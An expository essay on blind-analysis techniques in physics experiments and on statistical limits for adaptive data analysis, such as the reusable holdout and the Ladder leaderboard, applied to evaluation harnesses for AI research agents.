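IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, calls the opened part of its data a burn sample. Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the PeV Region in the Astrophysical Neutrino Spectrum*, used one in a search for very energetic neutrinos in nine years of data. They needed real events because they estimated the main background, cosmic-ray muons, from data rather than simulation. They chose the cuts and designed the background estimate with 10% of the data, then discarded that part, leaving 2,792.5 days.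 The burn sample had no events in the signal region, but this was weak evidence about the outcome, because the expected background was only 1.97 events in the final data and so about 0.2 in the burn sample. The final search found two events, consistent with background.

Abratenko, Andrade Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *First Search for Neutral Current Coherent Single-Photon Production in MicroBooNE*, developed their analysis mainly on simulated neutrino events overlaid on real cosmic rays, and used an open 10% of the data for validation. After the first cuts, they expected about 2,700 background events for every signal event, so plots of the open data at that stage could reveal practically nothing about the signal. They then froze the analysis and checked it on a sideband before unblinding. The final result uses the full exposure of the first three runs, which suggests that it includes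 the open 10%.

In one of its searches for MiniBooNE's excess, the collaboration opened the data in stages, from high energy to low. *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current quasi-elastic νₑ interactions* reports that the physicists looked first at events between 700 and 1,200 MeV, then between 500 and 700 MeV, and last between 200 and 500 MeV, where they expected the excess. Opening the higher energies first revealed less about the signal than a random sample would have, but it could not expose a fault confined to the lowest energies.

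### Choosing the fraction and deciding whether to keep it

Klein and Roodman say that physicists should in principle discard a slice larger than about 30% of the data, because any statistical bias in it would noticeably affect the final answer. Junk and Lyons are stricter and say that a group must omit the early data, whatever their size, to claim a fully blind analysis.

The stricter rule, discarding the opened slice, is the better default. If analysts tune a false signal into a 30% slice and then keep that slice, 55% of the false signal's size in standard deviations carries over into the full result. Discarding a 10% slice reduces the significance of a real effect by only 5%. For slices below about 1%, neither choice makes much difference, so there is little reason to give up the simpler claim that discarding allows.

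*Search for gravitational waves from galactic and extra-galactic binary neutron stars* excludes the playground, the data used for tuning, from the upper limit because tuning introduces a bias that the LIGO physicists could not account for. They still searched the playground for waves, since it might have contained the only detectable one. This is a sensible exception to the rule of excluding opened data from the result. Another exception is a slice used only as a check, provided that the analysts change nothing in response to it.

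The size of the slice depends on which faults it must reveal. If a fault affects N separate blocks of data, a random fraction f of the blocks will include at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

A fault in 30 blocks has a 96% chance of appearing in a 10% slice but only a 14% chance of appearing in a 0.5% slice. The slice must also be small enough to limit how much of the outcome it reveals. If the largest plausible effect would reach Z sigma in the full data, it will average Z√f sigma in a slice containing a fraction f of the data. To keep that average below 2 sigma, f must be less than 4/Z², which is 16% for a 5 sigma effect and 4% for a 10 sigma effect.

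A reasonable procedure is to open the smallest fraction of the data that would reveal the faults that matter, provided it is below 4/Z². If no fraction that small would reveal them, the analysts should look for those faults in control data instead. They should use the same blocks throughout. They should also exclude those blocks from the final result unless they wrote down an exception before opening them.

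## Releasing altered or summarised versions of the hidden data

A random slice lets analysts see a few hidden events in full, but some checks need all of them. Physicists may want to know whether a fitted curve describes the whole dataset, or whether the simulation predicts the right angles for the selected particles. They can run such checks on the hidden data if someone first alters the data so that the analysis would give a wrong answer, or if the software returns only a summary that does not depend on the answer.

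### Adding a secret number to the result

KTeV, the kaon experiment that measured a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, let its physicists fit all their data but changed the answer before anyone saw it. Klein and Roodman give the rule:

$$\text{displayed value} = \pm 1 \times \text{true value} + C.$$

A random number generator chose the sign and the offset C, and the physicists looked at neither. They could do everything except combine the event counts into the final ratio.

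The offset has to be large compared with what people already know. KTeV drew C from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60, in units of 10⁻⁴. Theorists expected an asymmetry between a few units and perhaps 15, and two earlier experiments had each measured it to within about 7. Someone who knew the asymmetry to ±7 beforehand, and then saw the true value plus C, would know it to

7 × 60 / √(7² + 60²) ≈ 6.95,

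which is almost no improvement. An offset with a width of only 7 would have cut the uncertainty to about 5.

A fixed offset cancels when analysts compare two versions of the same analysis. If a new cut moves the displayed value from 31 to 33, the true value has changed by 2, whatever C is. The secret sign hid whether it had gone up or down. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to evaluate its systematic errors fully, but it kept the offset hidden until a week before it announced the result. Revealing the sign probably did little harm, because the main worry was that analysts would steer the result towards an earlier or expected value, which they can't do without knowing the current result. Hiding the sign matters more when analysts simply want a larger number.

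The offset also lets two groups analyse the same data independently. Each group uses its own offset, so neither can adjust its work to match the other. When both are ready, they switch to a common offset to check whether they agree, still without knowing the answer. In a measurement of the muon's magnetism at Brookhaven, the answer depended on two frequencies. A different group measured each frequency, and both groups used secret offsets, so they could discuss their work without anyone being able to calculate the result.

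In the comparison of two training methods, a harness could add the same secret offset to every score of the new method. The agent could then examine all twenty runs with their labels and see how much each method's scores vary, without learning the true difference between the averages. As before, someone has to set the rule for discarding runs first. A single recognisable score can also reveal the offset. If a crashed run always scores 0, and one of the new method's runs appears with a score of −6.2, then the offset is −6.2.

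### BaBar's altered decay times

Adding an offset to the final number does not blind analysts if a plot shows them the same information. BaBar measured sin 2β, which describes how differently B mesons and their antiparticles decay. Other measurements suggested a value near 0.7, and the collaboration did not want that expectation to influence its result.

The experiment produced the mesons in pairs. The physicists used the decay of one meson to label the other as a B or an anti-B, and they measured the time between the two decays. This time is negative if the labelled meson decayed first. With no asymmetry, both kinds would give the same symmetric peak around zero. An asymmetry skews one kind towards positive times and the other towards negative times. A plot of the two kinds therefore revealed the asymmetry in two ways, because the curves differed from each other and each was lopsided around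 zero.

The physicists could not simply avoid these plots. Their fit assumed a particular shape for the distribution of decay times. They had measured that shape in much larger samples of other B decays, but they needed to check it on the rarer decays that carried the answer. They therefore plotted an altered time,

$$\Delta t_{\text{hidden}} = \pm 1 \times s \times \Delta t + \text{offset},$$

where s is +1 for one kind of meson and −1 for the other, and both the overall sign and the offset are secret.

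Suppose the B times average +0.5 picoseconds and the anti-B times average −0.5. Multiplying by s changes the second average to +0.5, so the two averages now match. If the overall sign is positive, an offset of −1.3 then moves both to −0.8. The analyst sees two peaks in nearly the same place and doesn't know where zero was.

Each altered distribution is still lopsided, so with enough data an analyst could work out the asymmetry from the shape alone. Klein and Roodman argue that in a sample of realistic size, statistical scatter effectively hid the asymmetry.

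The physicists could not draw the fitted curve on the plot for the same reason. A smooth curve has no scatter, so its lopsided shape would have been obvious. They looked instead at the residuals, the differences between the data and the curve. If the fit is good, the residuals scatter around zero whether sin 2β is 0 or 0.7.

Residuals are safe only if nobody can combine them with the data. If a bin contains 52 events and its residual is +4, the curve must pass through 48. Repeating this subtraction for every bin recovers the whole curve, so a harness should not release residuals alongside the counts for the same bins.

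BaBar later adopted the combined plot, which was simpler because the opposite leans of the two kinds cancel. By then the physicists had repeated the analysis often enough to know that this plot was an adequate check of the fit. It also keeps the result hidden as the dataset grows, whereas the altered times reveal more.

### Adding and removing events at SNO

An offset cannot hide a result that depends on the number of events, because anyone with the events can count them. SNO had this problem because it was measuring the flux of neutrinos from the Sun by counting the neutrons they knock loose in heavy water. A hidden box would not have suited SNO either, since its physicists needed to study the signal events. SNO had already published one measurement and wanted the second to be independent of it, so it changed the number of events in the data.

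Klein and Roodman describe two changes. The first added neutrons unrelated to the Sun. Cosmic-ray muons also knock neutrons loose, so SNO normally discarded everything recorded in the 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, the software left a short gap in this 20-second cut, which let some of those neutrons into the sample. A neutron in the detector typically lasted about 5 milliseconds before a chlorine nucleus captured it. The gap was close enough to 5 milliseconds to admit roughly as many neutrons as the physicists expected from solar neutrinos. The collaboration did not know when the gap began or how long it lasted.

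The added events have to look like the signal, or analysts will recognise them. The neutrons that followed muons had energies closely matching those of neutrons from a calibration source and of simulated solar events. Only the muon just before them distinguished them from the signal. A research agent that could see when each muon arrived could identify the added neutrons, so a harness that copied this method would also have to withhold those times.

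The second change removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 solar neutrons, and someone adds another 1,000 and then removes 30% of all events. The analysts know only that the number added was between 500 and 1,500 and that the share removed was between 20% and 40%.

| Change | Neutrons the analysts see | Possible number of solar neutrons |
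|---|---|---|
| Add only | 2,000 | 500 to 1,500 |
| Remove only | 700 | 875 to 1,167 |
| Add and remove | 1,400 | 250 to 1,833 |

Adding some events and removing others hides the most. Klein and Roodman point out that with additions alone, the true count can't exceed the visible one. If the visible count already looks too low, analysts may search harder for lost signal than for unsuspected background. With removals as well, the true count could be higher or lower than the visible one, because the analysts don't know which change had the larger effect.

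Klein and Roodman conclude that the altered count contains no information. That is slightly too strong if the analysts know the ranges, as in the table, but the remaining range is far wider than SNO's final uncertainty of about 8%.

Removing events at random also fails to hide proportions. If 40% of the events are neutrons beforehand, about 40% will be neutrons afterwards, whereas adding neutrons changes the proportion. Similarly, a harness cannot hide the difference between two training methods by deleting random runs, because the averages will stay roughly the same.

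Shortly before publication, SNO removed the added neutrons, restored the missing events and repeated its fits. The resulting flux was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second. The first measurement had given 5.09 million, a difference well within the uncertainties.

### MicroBooNE's "blind-safe" histograms

SNO altered its data and let the physicists study almost everything. One of the MicroBooNE groups looking for MiniBooNE's excess of electron neutrinos instead released a few plots of unaltered events. *Using Deep Learning Techniques to Search for the MiniBooNE Low Energy Excess* (Moon, 2020) explains how the group made them.

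The group could examine only about 7.5% of the data in full, and that sample contained too few electron neutrinos to test the selection well. It could also see candidates with energies above 700 MeV, because the sensitivity to the excess comes overwhelmingly from energies below 400 MeV. To check the selection at all energies, it needed plots that included the hidden events. Such plots could reveal an excess in two ways.

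One was the total number of events. The group used its simulation to calculate how many events the selection should find on average if there were no excess. It then worked out the 90% lower limit for a count with that average, and the software kept only that many events, chosen at random. If the average is 29, for instance, the count will be 22 or more about nine times in ten, so the software would keep 22 events whether the selection had found 29 or 50.

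The rule hides an excess but not a large deficit. If the selection finds only 18 events, the software cannot keep 22, and the plots will show the shortfall. With an average of 29, a count below 22 happens by chance about 8% of the time. The group's final count of 25 was below this average, but a limit of 22 would still have hidden that.

The other risk was that the shape of a plot would reveal the excess, which should appear at low energies. A histogram of neutrino energy could show it even without the total. The group therefore chose in advance variables that it considered insensitive to an excess, and the software made histograms of only those variables. The analysts did not get the events, so they could not plot anything else.

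Moon shows 23 of these histograms but does not describe any test of whether they are insensitive to an excess. The claim is easy to accept for some variables. Neutrinos interact throughout the detector whatever their energy, so a plot of where they interacted should look much the same with or without an excess. The proton's energy is a less obvious choice, because a low-energy neutrino cannot give a proton much energy.

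The small number of events provides some protection even if a variable is badly chosen. Suppose half the events fall in the lower half of a histogram when there is no excess, and 60% do when there is one. The difference would average about 0.9 sigma with 22 events and 9 sigma with 2,200. A group can run this calculation on simulated histograms before releasing any real ones, and should repeat it if the sample grows.

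Moon compares data and simulation with a p-value for each variable, in these histograms and in the sample above 700 MeV, and calls the results excellent. The group had frozen its selection by the end of this work.

### MiniBooNE's four steps

MiniBooNE had released even less when it opened its data in 2007. The experiment was built to test a claim by the earlier LSND experiment that muon neutrinos could oscillate, or change, into electron neutrinos over a short distance. The physicists hid every event that looked like an electron, which left about 99% of the beam events open. They also ran two separate analyses and, before unblinding, chose the more sensitive one as the main result.

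Roe, in *First Results from MiniBooNE*, sets out how the collaboration opened the hidden events.

| Step | What the physicists received |
|---|---|
| 1 | A goodness-of-fit value for each of a set of diagnostic variables |
| 2 | The plots behind those values |
| 3 | A goodness-of-fit value for the neutrino energy |
| 4 | The energy plot and the size of the fitted signal |

In the first three steps, the software compared the data with a simulation that already included an oscillation signal. The software had fitted the size of that signal to the hidden data but did not report the size. If the simulation had left the signal out, a real signal would have made it disagree with the data, and the bad fit would have suggested a discovery. With the signal included, a good fit was compatible with any amount of oscillation. The physicists also chose variables for the step 2 plots that would not show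 whether a signal had been added.

In step 1, the collaboration tested 12 variables in the main analysis and 46 in the other. All agreed acceptably with the simulation except the visible energy in the main analysis, which had a fit probability of 1%. If the 12 variables were independent, at least one value that low would turn up by chance about 11% of the time. This could easily have been a fluctuation, but the collaboration still decided to investigate.

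The physicists tested their background estimates again on sidebands and found nothing wrong. But they knew that the background rises at low energies, so they raised the minimum energy for the oscillation fit from 300 to 475 MeV, while agreeing to still report the events down to 300 MeV. They then repeated step 1 and this time went on to the next steps. In step 3 the fit probabilities were 99% for the main analysis and 52% for the other. They opened the box on 26 March 2007.

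Between 475 and 1,250 MeV, the main analysis found 380 events against an expected 358, an excess of 0.55 sigma. Between 300 and 475 MeV, it found 96 more events than expected, an excess of 3.7 sigma. The higher threshold had therefore removed the most striking feature of the data from the main fit. The two ranges together have an excess of 118 events, or roughly 2 to 2.5 sigma, depending on how strongly their systematic errors are correlated. The physicists had changed the headline result because of a single goodness-of-fit value, released without a plot.

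The change has a reasonable defence. The fit in step 1 could already include any amount of oscillation signal and still failed to describe the visible energy, which suggested a problem other than the signal MiniBooNE was looking for. Roe also reports that when the physicists later fitted everything above 300 MeV, oscillations did not reproduce how the excess varied with energy.

The physicists' promise to report the full range was just as important, because they made it before they knew what the low-energy events would show. If they had dropped those events, they might never have published the excess that MicroBooNE was later built to investigate. But the episode also shows that even a bare pass or fail can reveal something about the hidden data.

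### Opening the data in stages

MicroBooNE's groups avoided some of this difficulty by opening whole samples of events, starting with those least likely to contain the excess. The group whose histograms Moon describes chose the order using both energy, going from high to low, and a classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for how closely an event resembled the electron neutrinos the group was looking for. Kamp describes the three stages.

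| Stage | Events opened | What they could reveal about the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score below 0.7, or energy above 700 MeV | Very little |
| 2 | Score from 0.7 to 0.95, or energy from 500 to 700 MeV | A small part of it |
| 3 | Score above 0.95 and energy below 500 MeV | The outcome |

In the first stage, the low-scoring events test the background prediction, and the high-energy events test how well the simulation describes real electron neutrinos. If there were 20% fewer electron neutrinos above 700 MeV than predicted, the physicists would probably expect fewer at low energies too, because the same beam produces both. This is legitimate information about the background, but it could tempt someone to loosen the selection, so it is better to freeze the selection before opening the high-energy events, as the groups did.

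The second stage comes closer to the signal. Some low-energy neutrinos end up there because the detector measures their energy imperfectly. With an energy resolution of 15%, a 450 MeV neutrino has about a one in four chance of appearing above 500 MeV. Others end up there because the classifier gives them a mediocre score. These events are both more useful and riskier than those in the first stage because they more closely resemble the events still hidden.

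The entire collaboration had to approve each move to the next stage, and the groups had to pass their fake-data tests before opening the signal region. Klein and Roodman recommend involving people beyond the analysts in the decision to unblind, because colleagues who review the work before anyone knows the answer have to judge it by its method alone.

### What the early stages caught and missed

A second MicroBooNE group searched for electron neutrinos in events without pions, and split these events by whether protons were visible. *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current νₑ interactions without pions* reports that the group first opened events with low classifier scores, then those with intermediate scores. It opened the electron-neutrino candidates by energy, starting above 850 MeV for events with visible protons and above 900 MeV for those without. It then lowered the limit to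 650 MeV and finally to 150 MeV.

The group also had an unusually good control sample, because a second neutrino beam, NuMI, reaches the same detector at an angle. Electron neutrinos make up about 5% of that beam, compared with 0.5% of the main one, so ordinary electron neutrinos would hide any from a new source. The physicists could therefore test their selection on real electron neutrinos without learning the result of the main search. They expected 53 events with protons and found 54, and they expected 16.9 without protons and found 16.

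After the group opened all the main-beam data above 650 MeV, the p-values were 0.277 for events with protons, 0.206 for those without and 0.216 for the two combined. The group took this as support for continuing. The completed search found 53 events with protons against a prediction of 78.9, a deficit of 1.7 sigma. It found 31 without protons against a prediction of 27.8, with more events than predicted at the lowest energies. The combined p-value for the full energy range was 0.098. The agreement in the earlier stages was real, but the group could not have learned from it that the two samples would deviate from the prediction in different directions at low energies.

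The other group's result shows that approval can involve a fair amount of judgement. Kamp partly blames the poor final fit on a surplus between 800 and 900 MeV, which was in the first-stage data and so would have been visible before the group opened the signal region. The energy plot's ten bins gave a chi-squared of 25.3, and the three bins below 500 MeV contributed 7.9 of that. If correlations between bins are ignored, the seven bins that were already open contributed about 17, and chance would produce a misfit that large only a few percent of the time.

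Kamp nevertheless describes the agreement in the early stages as good. This is defensible, because the other variables agreed well with the simulation (the p-values for the electron's energy and angle, for example, were 0.42 and 0.48) and showed no similar narrow surplus. But a group that examines dozens of plots will nearly always find some that agree well and some that agree badly. It can avoid arguments about which plots matter by deciding in advance which ones can stop the process and at what p-value.

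### When a check fails

If a check fails, the analysts may look for a cause in data that are already open, as MiniBooNE did in its sidebands. They then have the same options as after a failed validation region, and can also restrict the main result to a range they trust, provided they report what they left out.

Blinded analysts should not keep changing the analysis until the check passes. They would learn from each attempt whether the change brought the analysis closer to the hidden data, and so would be tuning it on data they cannot see. If a check has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will pass. A record of every attempt, including the failures, lets readers judge how much weight to give a final pass.

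Changing the selection halfway through also moves events across the boundaries between stages. An event that scored 0.97 under the old classifier may score 0.90 under the new one and so move from the hidden sample to an open one. The software has to keep such events hidden until the group decides to open them. Events that everyone has already examined can also move into the signal region. The group can count these and leave them out of the result, or at least report how many there are.

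A harness can release an experiment's results in the same order, starting with those that depend least on the outcome. For the two training methods, it might first release every run's score on a task that neither method should affect. If those scores differ between the methods, something is wrong with the setup, and the agent can fix it before seeing any scores that bear on the comparison. The harness might next release scores from early in training. Like MicroBooNE's intermediate sample, these may already hint at which method will win, so the agent should freeze its analysis before seeing them. Someone other than the agent should then decide whether to release the final scores.

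## Measuring how much a release gives away

The MicroBooNE and MiniBooNE physicists relied mostly on judgement to decide which plots and verdicts were safe to release. Research on adaptive data analysis, in which later steps depend on earlier results from the same data, offers ways to calculate what is safe. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) sums up the field's central result, that limiting the information early steps reveal also limits the bias in later ones.

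### Counting the possible releases

The simplest measure is the number of different outputs the harness could have returned. A pass or fail verdict has two possible values, so ten verdicts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If the outputs released before commitment have at most 2ᵇ possible combinations, together they carry at most b bits.

Suppose the agent then commits to a test with a false-positive rate of α, which is the chance of finding an effect when none exists. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove that the true false-positive rate is at most 2^b × α. The proof is short:

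1. For each possible release y, the agent would commit to some particular test. Call it test y.
2. If the agent had chosen test y without seeing any data, it would give a false positive with probability at most α.
3. The agent can get a false positive only if at least one of these tests gives one on the hidden data. The probability of that is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$P(\text{false positive}) \le \sum_y P(\text{test } y \text{ gives a false positive}) \le 2^b\alpha.$$

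The result still holds if the agent makes random choices, because the argument applies to every sequence of random numbers the agent might use. The proof requires no assumptions about how the agent thinks or how the data are distributed.

One verdict can therefore raise a 5% false-positive rate to at most 10%, and a simple example reaches that limit. Suppose two training methods are equally good and the harness reveals only which one has the higher average. The agent then commits to a one-sided test of whether that method is better. The test gives a false positive when the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors in the chosen direction. Because the agent always chooses the direction of the observed difference, a difference that large in either direction gives a false positive, and the rate is 5% + 5% = 10%.

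A stricter threshold allows more verdicts. Background alone exceeds 5 sigma with a probability of about 0.00000029, so after ten verdicts the false-positive rate is at most 2^10 × 0.00000029 ≈ 0.0003.

To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% after ten verdicts, the agent can test at 0.05/1,024 ≈ 0.00005, or about 3.9 sigma. This stricter threshold raises the difference needed for a positive result from 0.74 to 1.74 points in the comparison with ten runs of each method, where the standard error was 0.45 points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check each change on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change was accepted, and the method divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

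More detailed feedback uses up the allowance much faster. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system that improves the software around AI agents, calculates how much several kinds of feedback give away. The table applies its formulas to a validation set of 100 tasks. The last column gives the number of rounds after which a 5 sigma test's false-positive rate is still guaranteed to be below 5%.

| Returned in each round | Possible values | Bits | Rounds allowed |
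|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the score improved | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Number of tasks solved | 101 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Which tasks changed, and in which direction | 3¹⁰⁰ | 158 | 0 |

The count of possible values has to cover everything the agent receives. If a pass/fail verdict comes with a running time in milliseconds, the release has far more than two possible values.

The agent may also no longer be blind even when the count is low. In the training example, a single bit revealed the direction of the outcome. The counting bound limits how often the agent will announce an effect that does not exist, but an agent that expects a certain answer can still use that bit to decide when to stop looking for errors.

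### Checks that usually pass

Verdicts give away less if the harness stops answering once it has reported a set number of failures. Until then, the agent may submit any yes-or-no check. Dwork and colleagues call this method SparseValidate.

MiniBooNE tested 58 variables across its two analyses before opening its plots. If software had returned a pass or fail for each, there would have been 2⁵⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, possible results, and the counting bound would have been useless. If it had run the checks in a fixed order and stopped at the first failure, there would have been only 59 possible results, one for each check that could fail first and one for passing them all. A 5 sigma test would then have had a false-positive rate of at most 0.00002.

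If the physicists changed the analysis after a failure and ran the series once more, there would be at most 59² = 3,481 histories, and the limit would rise to 0.001. This quantifies the earlier advice not to keep changing an analysis until it passes.

### The bias of a selected result

The counting bound assumes that every release reveals as much as possible about the hidden data. A noisy release may take millions of values and still reveal very little. For such cases, *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

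Suppose an analyst could report any of several estimates, each with a standard deviation of σ, and chooses one after seeing a release. Let T be the chosen analysis, φ_T its result, and μ_T the average that this analysis would give over many repetitions of the experiment. Then

$$\left|E[\varphi_T - \mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\varphi)},$$

where I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the full set of estimates. The left side is the bias. The result holds for estimates whose tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve.

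The proof starts from the fact that if knowing the choice shifts the chosen estimate's expected value by Δ, the choice must carry at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats of information about that estimate. The average of Δ² over all choices is therefore at most 2σ²I, and taking the square root gives the bound. If the choice is independent of the estimates, the information and the bias are both zero.

Now take the 10% subsample. Its average equals the full average plus noise with nine times the variance, so the ratio of signal to noise is 1/9. For bell curves, Russo and Zou give the information as

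$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx 0.053 \text{ nats}.$$

The bias is then at most √(2 × 0.053) ≈ 0.32σ. This bound applies when the analyst has one statistic and can choose how to report it, such as which of two training methods to call better. If the methods are equal and the analyst always picks the one that leads in the slice, the average bias in the full result is 0.25σ, fairly close to the bound.

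The formula also identifies some releases that are entirely safe. In data that follow a bell curve, the spread of a sample is independent of its average. Russo and Zou use this to show that choosing the most variable of several biological markers does not bias its measured average. A harness could likewise release the spread of scores within each training method without revealing anything about the difference between the methods' averages, although the spread across both methods together would reveal the size of that difference. Releasing the spread within each method is not entirely safe if the spread depends on the average, as it often does for scores that are percentages of correct answers.

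### Choosing among many analyses

In the earlier example of ten tuned cuts, a 10% slice biased the full result by about 1.0 sigma, three times the 0.32 above. The bias was larger because the analyst could choose among many combinations of cuts, and a slice reveals something about each one.

With m independent candidate statistics, the slice carries 0.053 nats about each, or 0.053m in total. But the analyst reports only one, and a choice among m options cannot carry more than ln m nats. The bound uses the smaller of the two numbers. The last column of the table shows the actual average bias when no effect exists and the analyst reports the candidate that did best in the slice.

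| Candidates | Nats in a 10% slice | ln m | Bound on bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 2.3 | 1.0σ | 0.5σ |
| 100 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.0σ | 0.8σ |
| 1,000 | 53 | 6.9 | 3.7σ | 1.0σ |

Above about 85 candidates, the logarithm sets the bound, and going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises it by less than a quarter. The bound is loose here because ln m is the limit for an analyst who sees all the data. An analyst who sees a slice can create that much bias only within the slice, and a fraction √f of it carries over to the full result. For 1,000 candidates this gives 0.32 × 3.7 ≈ 1.2σ, close to the actual 1.0σ.

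Real candidates are rarely independent. Two selections that differ in one cut share most of their events, so a thousand variants of one analysis may behave like a few dozen independent ones. A strong effect also reduces the bias. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, only one of which reflected a real effect. As they strengthened that effect, the largest estimate was more often the real one, and the bias fell.

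Mutual information has a serious weakness as a safety measure because it is an average. Suppose a harness usually returns nothing but occasionally crashes and prints all the hidden scores. It reveals little on average, but after a crash the agent can choose an analysis whose result looks highly significant. Dwork and colleagues show that a release with a mutual information of k bits can raise the probability of an error from δ to as much as k/(2 log₂(1/δ)). For a 5 sigma test and one bit of mutual information, that probability is 2.3%. If the release could take only two values, the probability would be at most 0.00006%.

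To control rare errors, Dwork and colleagues propose a stricter quantity called max-information. It measures the most that any release can change the probability of any dataset, apart from a small permitted chance of failure. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows how to turn a limit on mutual information into one on max-information, which gives a much better correction for p-values than Russo and Zou's. For the one-statistic slice, their correction guarantees only that a 5% test has a false-positive rate below 20%. When the analyst only picks the direction of a one-sided test, the actual rate is 7.5%.

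### Repeated questions

Answers that are harmless individually can reveal hidden data when combined. Subtracting one total from another can recover a hidden count exactly, and noise added to each answer averages out if the agent keeps asking.

Suppose the harness reports the difference between two training methods with random noise ten times as large as the difference's own statistical error σ.

| Times the agent asks | Noise left after averaging | Information | Bound on bias |
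|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10σ | 0.005 nats | 0.1σ |
| 100 | 1σ | 0.35 nats | 0.8σ |
| 10,000 | 0.1σ | 2.3 nats | 2.1σ |

Answering a repeated question with the same noisy number prevents the simplest version of this. But an agent could leave out a different run each time and get fresh noise for nearly the same quantity. KTeV's secret offset never changes, so it doesn't average away, but it cancels when analysts subtract one answer from another.

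Russo and Zou show that the information an analyst gains is the sum of what each answer adds to the previous ones. They suggest setting a limit on the total in advance and stopping when the answers reach it. Adding noise to the answers still helps, provided that the noise grows with the number of questions. The error after k adaptive questions can grow like √k with exact answers, but grows no faster than the fourth root of k with suitably chosen noise. After 10,000 questions, those factors are 100 and 10.

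Dwork and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an experiment on pure noise. They generated data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on fresh data. They put 10,000 examples in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set, which analysts keep aside to check their results. The simulated analyst used the holdout twice, first to check which attributes were correlated with the label in both sets, and then to measure the accuracy of a classifier that combined up to 500 of those attributes.

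The reported accuracy was over 63%, which a rough calculation can explain. In 10,000 examples, a chance correlation is typically about 0.01. About 500 attributes exceed that in both sets with the same sign, and their average correlation in the holdout is about 0.015. The classifier adds up all 500, which shifts its total towards the correct label by about 500 × 0.015 = 7.5, while the total's standard deviation is √500 ≈ 22. That shift of 0.34 standard deviations makes the classifier right 63% of the time, even though no single attribute was useful and each answer about one seemed to reveal almost nothing.

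### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' solution, called Thresholdout, lets the analyst see the training set freely but puts software between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a function that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier labels it correctly. The software then follows these steps:

1. It computes the function's average on the training set and on the holdout.
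2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the software adds random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with noise added, draws new noise for the threshold, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

As long as the results hold up, the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy. The analyst can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

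In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and estimated the accuracy to within the threshold of 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had a weak real relationship with the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not hide the relationship.

Both experiments used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires, and the formal guarantee needs far more data. Suppose an analyst wants 100 answers, all within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, and a budget of ten failures. The theorem then requires about 14 million holdout examples. If the analyst had fixed all 100 questions in advance, about 415 would be enough, and giving each question its own fresh set of 415 would take 41,500. For a modest number of questions, splitting the data therefore provides a guarantee with less data than Thresholdout, which has a formal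 advantage only when there are very many questions. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use.

### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions face a similar problem. Participants submit predictions, see their scores on a public leaderboard and use the scores to improve their next entry. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limits how often people can submit, rounds the scores and uses a separate set of hidden data for the final ranking.

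Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that reports a new error rate only if it is lower than the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step. The leaderboard rounds the new rate to a multiple of the step before displaying it. If the improvement is too small, it displays the old rate again, so a participant who makes a tiny change cannot find out whether it helped.

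The guarantee holds because an error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by a step of 0.05 only about 20 times, however many entries someone submits. A list of when those improvements happened and what the new scores were therefore describes the whole history. For 1,000 entries, Blum and Hardt's formula puts the length of that list at 358 bits at most. With a description that short, about 50,000 test examples are enough to keep the displayed score within 0.1 of the true best error rate, with 95% confidence. For 100 entries, the same guarantee needs about 40,000 examples, so ten times as many entries require only a quarter more data.

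The Ladder's error grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^{1/3} for k entries and n test examples. With ordinary leaderboards such as Kaggle's, the error can grow like √k. Blum and Hardt tested both with an attack designed to create as much bias as possible. The accuracy of Kaggle's method fell rapidly with the number of entries, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. They also replayed real entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, where little overfitting had occurred, and found no statistically significant difference between the two leaderboards.

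The guarantee covers a single sequence of entries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A harness that runs several copies of an agent should therefore keep one record for all of them.

The Ladder is useful while an agent is improving a method on validation data, but it does not blind the agent to the outcome. If the experiment tests whether a new method beats an old one, the first improvement the Ladder reports may reveal the result.

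### How close these limits are to the truth

Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard with k entries and n examples can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k/n), even if the participants fix all their entries in advance. For 1,000 entries and 50,000 examples, this lower bound is about 0.01 and the Ladder's guarantee is about 0.07, ignoring constant factors in both. No method could therefore improve on the Ladder's guarantee by more than a modest factor for a leaderboard of this size.

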